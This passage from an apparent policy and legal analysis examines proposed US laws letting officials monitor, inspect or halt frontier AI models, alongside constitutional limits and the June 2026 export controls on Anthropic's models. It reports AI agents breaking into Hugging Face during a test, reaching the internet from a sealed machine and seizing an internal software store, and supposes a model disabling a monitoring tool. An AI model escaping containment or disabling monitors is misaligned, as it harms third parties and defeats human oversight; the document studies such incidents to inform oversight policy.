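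The power to stop matters most when officials and the company disagree. On 27 June OpenAI's staff decided that a hacking test could continue. An official who thought otherwise could only have asked them to reconsider. Monitoring alone still has some value, since officials can warn likely victims or alert the police, but warnings do little against a company willing to accept bad publicity.

Opponents object that a power to stop turns monitoring into licensing. Formally the two differ, because if officials do nothing, a licensing system keeps the model off the market, while an emergency power to stop lets the company go ahead. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a developer planning an expensive launch will probably ask officials first and hesitate if they don't answer.

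The other objection is that developers will report less if reporting can get their models suspended. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, but nobody is hurt. If it reports this, there is a 20% chance that officials suspend the model for 45 days, costing the developer $10 million a day. The expected cost of reporting is 0.2 × 45 × $10 million = $90 million. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that officials find out after 60 days. They could then fine it $1 million for each of those days, or $60 million in total, and might also suspend the model. If the chance and length of suspension are the same as before, the expected cost of silence is 0.3 × ($60 million + $90 million) = $45 million, half the expected cost of reporting.

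Without a power to stop, reporting the incident would cost the developer nothing in this example, and hiding it would cost $18 million. So the objection is right that a power to stop can give developers a reason to hide incidents, but lawmakers can counter that incentive. If officials suspended 80% of the developers they caught hiding an incident, hiding it would cost 0.3 × ($60 million + $360 million) = $126 million, and reporting would be cheaper again. Lawmakers could also make discovery more likely, for instance by requiring outside evaluators to report what they find.

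### Four American proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The details in the table come from the texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

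MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Anthropic's proposal is an early private draft that it has shared with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the proposal's main terms and takes the coverage figures from a policy framework Anthropic published in June. In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of the proposal mention no such provision.

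| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Companies that offer outsiders AI systems costing over $100 million in computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from them the previous year | Developers of foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
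| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A planned release, or deployment after a substantial change | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
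| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | The National Security Agency (NSA) | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one | Company must report an incident within 15 days; no limit on how long an order lasts | 30 days for a review, with one 30-day extension | Evaluators must report an imminent danger within 72 hours |
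| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day for breaking an order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day for breaking an order | None reported | None reported |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a federal court once there is a final order | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; an appeals court within 60 days | None reported | A judge rules before any halt; no later appeal reported |

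The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model's deployment, training or use inside the company developing it if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Press accounts are broadly right about this power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes an authority to halt the deployment of "dangerous models", but many dangerous models would not meet the bill's standard, and the authority extends beyond deployment. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives the correct standard and mentions the criminal penalties.

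The bill gives a developer little protection in the first weeks. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until the secretary issues a final one. If no final order is issued, the provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the company may have lost that time without an ordinary court examining the evidence. ARI's blueprint would require officials to go to court after 72 hours.

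A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts. The secretary must publish the order, with redactions, and lift it once the danger has passed. A company that challenged the order in court would have to show that it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is harder than showing that the secretary was probably wrong.

Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection, because Commerce would have to persuade a judge first. Anthropic would be regulated by this law, so it has an interest in making a halt difficult. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which The News International notes are high, aren't unusually favourable to Anthropic, because California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures. Requiring a judge's approval is a bigger concession to developers than the thresholds.

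The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has its own interest in this, because export controls cut off access to two of its models in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that expressly covers the president, but that clause applies only to actions taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials who gave a different reason could still use other laws.

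### The Kill Switch Act and structured testing

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face intrusion, but their bill might not have applied to it. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Timing may partly explain the mismatch. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

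The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which doesn't describe another company's live database. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that its test was structured throughout.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers a prototype that a company never offers to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems offered to third parties. The bill covers only companies that offer such technology to third parties, but it defines the technology only by what its computing power cost. A court could therefore decide that a company covered because of its commercial models must also be able to shut down its internal ones.

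Excluding tests is partly justified, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would have a reason to test less if every result counted as an incident. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face intrusion by ending the exclusion when a model gets outside its test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, asked for language on containment in that bill too (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

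The FRONTIER Act is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, which fell below SB 53's threshold.

### One model under all four proposals

A hypothetical developer, Cedar, has earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. On 1 March, its internal tests show that a new model can seriously help attackers disable hospital and power networks. Nobody has been harmed. Cedar's engineers already use the model, and the company plans to release it on 1 May.

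Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar is large enough to need a licensed outside evaluator with access to its records, staff and systems. If the evaluator decides on 1 March that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary by 4 March. The secretary could stop the model's release and internal use that day. If Cedar waited until 14 March to ask for a hearing, the secretary would have until 13 April to rule, and could then issue a final order lasting until 12 July. Cedar could not ask a court to review the order's merits until 13 April, 40 days after the halt began.

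This timetable depends on the evaluator's judgment. Cedar hires and pays the evaluator, so the evaluator may prefer to call the danger serious but not imminent. The bill discourages this by requiring Commerce to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. Cedar could also argue that a dangerous ability is not yet an impending catastrophe.

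The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow a stop in this case, because Cedar found the problem in a structured test and a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. It would be different if, on 10 March, the model had disabled a monitoring tool while doing ordinary coding for Cedar's staff. If the Act covered a model that Cedar had not yet released, the homeland security secretary could then order it shut down as soon as officials had confirmed what happened. But Cedar would have until 25 March to report the incident.

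Under the American AI Security Act, Cedar would have to give the NSA access to the model before releasing it. If the review started on 1 April, it would end on 1 May, or on 31 May if the agency used its extension. According to MeriTalk, Cedar generally couldn't release the model without carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. This is the closest of the four proposals to a licence, because every covered model has to wait. But it would do little to restrict Cedar's engineers, who could apparently keep using the model during the review.

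Gottheimer defends a government review by arguing that private testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. Daniel Ho of Stanford said of an earlier bill, which would have required federal approval, that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and that lawmakers should also require reports of harm afterwards, according to Biometric Update. A 30-day review can't show how customers will use a model months later.

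Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask the federal court in Washington to stop the use of a model, but only if the evaluator had reported an imminent danger by 4 March. Published accounts mention no deadline for the ruling. American judges can issue emergency orders within days, but in this case the judge would have to assess a technical forecast, and the model would stay in use until the ruling.

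### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The proposals also differ over preemption, which is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ceiling stops states from imposing stricter rules, while a federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed. California's recommendations would set a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53 now allows 15 days. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline as a ceiling, it would displace both. If it set 72 hours as a floor, California could adopt the 48-hour deadline but could not keep the 15-day one.

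The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, and regulate most uses of AI. A state power to shut down a model doesn't clearly fall in any of the three restricted areas, so the bill might allow the one California is considering, though a developer would probably argue that California's power would conflict with the federal system.

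Obernolte wants uniform national standards so that developers don't face a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trump also wants "one Federal Standard". Trahan has moved away from Obernolte's position, and on 19 November she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without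 him. Reports of the revision mention no change to the emergency orders.

Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules and is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits that would set a federal floor. His Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's account of Gottheimer's bill doesn't mention state laws.

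Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a third speaker, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, criticised a three-year limit on state laws in the FRONTIER Act. That limit was in an earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, whereas the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date.

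Fiefia's own bill, which failed in Utah this year, shows how hard a floor could be to apply. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. The deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but the right to sue is stronger than anything in that bill. Congress would need to specify whether a court should compare the provisions one at a time and keep only the stronger ones, or ask whether the Utah law as a whole protects people better.

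### The bills after the November elections

None of the four proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. The American AI Security Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The three bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before 3 January. Lieu wants his bill passed by then, and his influence has grown since House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

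The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, which makes a floor more likely to pass than it was in July. Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But Trump can veto any bill. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, that would require at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

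Some Republicans are interested. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, and Moran is one of its chairs. But if Trahan drops the ceiling to win over Democrats, she may lose Obernolte and the Republicans who came with him. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the elections have made that compromise harder to reach on Obernolte's terms.

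### Testing the two objections

Officials could show how much they need a power to stop by counting how often companies ignore their findings. The American testing centre could publish how many serious problems it has found, how many developers fixed before release, and how many models were released with problems unfixed. If developers fixed nearly everything, the power would matter only for rare refusals. The figures would probably make the industry look more responsive than it is, since companies that volunteer for tests are more likely to act on the results.

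If the licensing objection is right, companies will start to wait for official approval even when the law doesn't require it. After a law had been in force for a year, researchers could compare the number of formal orders with the number of releases that developers delayed after informal contact with officials. Two orders and thirty such delays, for example, would suggest that the emergency power was working like a licensing requirement.

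Researchers could test the objection that a power to stop makes companies less candid by looking at who found each incident first. Counting incident reports wouldn't settle the question, because incidents may become more common as companies use more agents. If developers reported 80% of known incidents before the power took effect and 50% afterwards, with victims and journalists finding the rest, the power would probably have made companies less open. Researchers could sooner compare what companies tell European and American officials. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to explain the same break-ins to the European Commission, which can order a model off the market, and to American officials, who have no such statutory power. If the companies told the Commission less, that would support the objection, although European reporting duties and the wording of each request would also affect what they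 disclosed.

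## What American law allows a government to demand

American officials who questioned OpenAI about its break-ins have mostly relied on laws written for other purposes. Most of the largest developers are American, so the scope of those laws and the constitutional limits on any new one will largely determine how far governments can go in monitoring AI development.

### Powers already in federal law

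*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concludes that the federal government could not track and license frontier AI without new legislation, but that several existing statutes would let officials do part of this.

The most promising law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to include many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which could cover training runs, security measures and test results. Another part of the Act lets the government allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could reserve advanced chips for developers that meet safety conditions, but no administration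 has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act is temporary, and its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a reporting duty based on it lasts only as long as Congress keeps extending the Act.

Export controls restrict where a technology goes. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies can't send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a control on a model's weights could affect which of a developer's engineers may work on it. Officials can also impose controls quickly. In August 2022 they sent the chip company Nvidia a letter imposing a new licence requirement, effective immediately, on some sales to China and Russia. But officials learn little from these controls about a model that stays in the United States with American staff,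 and the controls generally don't apply to software that its maker has published without restrictions.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is similarly limited to transactions involving a foreign country or national. The president can investigate, regulate or prohibit these transactions once he has declared an emergency that comes at least largely from abroad. The Biden administration relied on the Act to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who could use what they bought to train a dangerous model. When an American company trains a model on its own machines in the United States, no foreign party is involved. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and lawyers don't know whether model weights count.

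The government can attach conditions to its own spending too. LawAI expects courts to uphold an executive order that puts safety terms in federal AI contracts, such as an outside audit before release, because courts require only that such an order have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. A developer could avoid the terms by not selling to the government. Officials might partly prevent this by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that reject the terms, but that would be a novel step. Conditions on grants would probably need a vote in Congress.

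The FTC comes closest to having a general right to ask questions. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, it can make companies hand over confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It could ask every frontier developer for its security alerts from the past year, but it would get documents, not access to a model. Under section 5, it can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. Most of its cases over poor data security ended in settlements that required particular precautions and outside audits, and in several other cases it required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. A similar settlement with an AI developer could amount to supervising that company. But the FTC would have to proceed one company at a time, and its job is to protect consumers, so section 5 is poorly suited to dangers such as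 weapons development.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to creating a federal monitoring duty. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training runs and security measures, identify who held the model weights, and submit the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The duty would have covered research prototypes above the threshold, even if the company had no plan to release them.

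The department began demanding reports in January 2024 but published few details. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered training planned for the next six months. It never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the order was legal, arguing that the Act is about increasing production, not restricting it, and that AI isn't a national emergency. The LawAI memorandum calls these arguments legally dubious but accepts that the order was unusually aggressive. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The 2023 order required continuing reports in peacetime. Trump revoked it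 before any court had ruled on its legality, so a future president who revived the reporting duty would still face a first legal test.

### Whether Congress has given an agency the power

A judge hearing that test case would first ask whether Congress had authorised the demand. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency lost because a little-used section of the Clean Air Act didn't clearly allow it to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

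A government that requests quarterly reports claims much less power than that. Licensing every frontier model under the Defense Production Act would be a comparable claim, and a court would probably reject it. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for approving models will need new legislation. Both favour restricting dangerous models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this legal obstacle.

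Even under a new statute, the government's powers would depend on the wording. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring companies objected to paying for government-approved observers on their boats. Federal law allowed the observers but didn't clearly make these companies pay. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

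The same dispute could easily arise over evaluators at AI companies. If Congress required developers to admit them but didn't specify who pays or whether they may read staff messages, a judge would decide. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define "frontier model" and update the definition every year. So the supervision Wills recommends is possible, but Congress would have to write the officials' discretion into the statute. Mark and Scher also warn that the procedures agencies must follow to make rules may be too slow for AI.

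### Searches and surprise inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 the owner of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, refused to admit a workplace-safety inspector without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

The warrant it required is fairly easy to get. An inspector without evidence of a violation can instead show a judge that the agency picked the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting a fixed share of the companies in an industry each year. He can also apply without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

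Some industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard because the state closely regulated vehicle dismantling. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest and a real need to inspect without a warrant. The law must also give owners notice to expect inspections and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

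In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a city rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. The majority said the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, despite a long history of licensing and other rules. Outside those industries, the government normally can't punish a business for refusing an inspection until the business has had a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker.

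Frontier AI currently looks more like hotels than like a closely regulated industry. Centuries of rules for innkeepers did not put hotels in that category, so less than a year of disclosure rules under SB 53 probably doesn't put frontier AI there either.

*Donovan v. Dewey*, the 1981 mining case, gives supporters of inspection a good reply. The Court said that a long history of regulation isn't essential, since otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. The *Patel* majority observed that hotels, unlike the four industries, pose no clear and significant risk to the public. After the break-ins of 2026, a government could seriously argue that frontier AI poses such a risk. Its case would be much stronger if Congress had first created a licensing system with regular inspections. But if any new set of rules could make an industry "closely regulated", legislators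 could remove the protection whenever they liked, and the *Patel* majority wanted to keep the exception narrow.

### Making a company publish information

A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so it must satisfy the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale, courts can use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.

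The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the extra information. Under this test, a state can make a company disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

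*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to use. California had required certain pregnancy centres, most of them opposed to abortion, to tell women about state-funded services that included abortion. The Supreme Court considered the notice controversial. Companies have since argued that other factual disclosures are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

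In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies, but California had also made companies address politically charged subjects that the state had chosen.

#### The rulings of 2026

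The first major test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion, in which he found that the summaries help customers compare models and therefore probably count as commercial speech. He applied the intermediate test and held that xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning later.

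xAI appealed and wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the most lenient test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesman for ARI, which joined a brief supporting California, thought xAI's chances were "probably pretty low". At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November.

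Nine days before that hearing, a different Ninth Circuit panel had ruled two to one on California's climate disclosure laws, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority concluded that California can probably make large companies report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, because those reports are factual and useful to investors, but probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers.

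The panel also rejected a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the judges objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, including future laws and lawsuits, and make value-laden judgements about how climate change should affect their business. These rulings are provisional because the court decided only which claims are likely to succeed.

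State laws, unlike a federal law, can also be challenged for regulating work done entirely outside the state. xAI made this argument in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over an AI law that includes disclosure duties, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court weakened the argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

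### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) confirmed that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the government research data to sell its pesticides. Under the law in force from 1972 to 1978, the government promised to keep such data confidential. The Supreme Court held that if the government broke that promise, it could owe Monsanto compensation. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew that officials might disclose it, so they had no such claim.

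A legislature can therefore reduce the risk by stating in advance what officials will publish. Developers could answer that the choice isn't free if they can't sell a model without giving up a secret. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a farmer's property. But the Court distinguished raisins from hazardous products like Monsanto's pesticides, so a developer would have to persuade judges that a frontier model is not similarly hazardous.

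A developer that wins a Fifth Amendment claim usually receives payment, while the law stays in force. If the government published a training method and destroyed $2 billion of its value, it might owe the developer that amount, but the developer normally couldn't use the Fifth Amendment to stop publication. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). Judge Bernal didn't suspend the law on that ground either.

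Showing a trade secret to officials in confidence is much safer than publishing it, because the secret keeps most of its value if only officials see it. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authorisation commit a crime, and the EU's procedures also restrict who can see a company's file.

### A published safety framework

Most of what SB 53 requires in a safety framework is a description of what the developer does, such as how it protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. These descriptions are similar to the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make companies publish, so a court would probably uphold these requirements.

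The summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 also requires are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A developer that estimates whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is making a prediction, much like a company that estimates how climate change will affect its business. California could reply that the developer is assessing its own product, using a method it chose, and that the danger of biological weapons is less politically divisive than climate policy. The state could more easily defend requiring the facts behind the estimate, such as which tests the developer ran and how the model scored.

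Lawyers disagree most about what makes a company's speech commercial. Judge Bernal reasoned that customers need information to choose between products, which doesn't apply to a model that nobody can buy, such as OpenAI's research prototype. The *Sanchez* majority's reasoning about investors might apply, because they could want to know about dangers inside a company's laboratory. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he wrote that emissions reports don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, a state could find it hard to make developers publish anything about internal models.

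### A confidential incident report

Courts are more likely to uphold a demand for confidential incident reports than any other demand. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can require reports from a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing, if the agency has the authority, the request is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. A corporation also has no constitutional privilege against incriminating itself, so the duty to report can stand even if a report leads to a lawsuit. A company's trade secret claim is weak if the law keeps the report confidential.

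Confidentiality doesn't entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harm, even though only state officials would have seen the assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court objected to the state making businesses "opine" on the risk.

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty, and make its rule easier to defend in court, by requiring companies to report specific events rather than opinions. "An agent reached the internet from a sealed test machine on 26 May" is a fact about the company's own operations, while SB 53's test of a "materially increased" risk calls for a judgement.

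### An unannounced inspection with access to weights

A law that let officials enter a developer's offices without a warrant and examine its model weights would probably fail in court today, because courts haven't recognised AI as a closely regulated industry. A law that required an administrative warrant would have a good chance of surviving. Inspectors with a warrant could still arrive unannounced, though critics of inspection are right that the Constitution forbids surprise searches on an official's word alone.

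Getting the warrant would take little time. OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal software store, and it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. If Congress had authorised such inspections and OpenAI had been due for one, an official could have applied for a warrant on 6 July and arrived that afternoon, though without a tip or a report the official would have chosen that day only by luck.

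Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which people can't read. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal court that the source code of his encryption program was speech, partly because programmers read such code to exchange ideas. Whether weights are protected matters more for a law that stops a developer from publishing them than for one that lets an inspector examine them, because an inspection doesn't prevent anyone from speaking.

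An inspector would also need engineers who know the company's systems to load a frontier model and switch off its safeguards, and a search warrant doesn't clearly oblige them to build anything. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, and argued that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped its request, so the courts never settled the point. The statute could require developers to provide working access, as the EU's implementing regulation does, but a developer could then challenge that requirement as compelled speech.

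## Whether a government would misuse the power

With a warrant, inspectors could lawfully enter a developer's offices, but the warrant wouldn't stop their superiors from misusing what they learn. Critics fear four kinds of misuse:

- Officials could favour friends, for instance by giving a politically connected bank early access to a model that finds security flaws.
- They could punish critics by discovering a safety problem whenever a company annoys them.
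- They could direct what models say, by holding up a review until the developer changes its model's answers about an election.
- They could take capabilities for themselves, such as a hacking tool that the developer had decided not to release.

American officials had no AI-specific right to inspect developers in 2026, so there is no record of how they would use one. But the government twice used other powers against Anthropic, first its power over military purchasing, starting in February, and then its power over trade, in June.

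### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, meant for general use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

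On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

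Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards, which could have let a spy use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, questions the legal basis for the controls but accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave the fear a factual basis.

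Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the government had assessed the risks itself and that the law didn't require it to consult other departments before sending such a letter (S&P Global, 2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House about the models. The government can also argue that it had to act fast, because a public consultation would have told foreign spies about the weakness while they could still use it.

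According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set by statute. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and officials haven't published their assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with the company's account.

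The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet isn't an export. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, yet his letter covered every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

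Nvidia received a private letter of this kind in 2022, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented. The article reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has produced direct evidence of that motive for the June controls.

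### Influence over who gets new models

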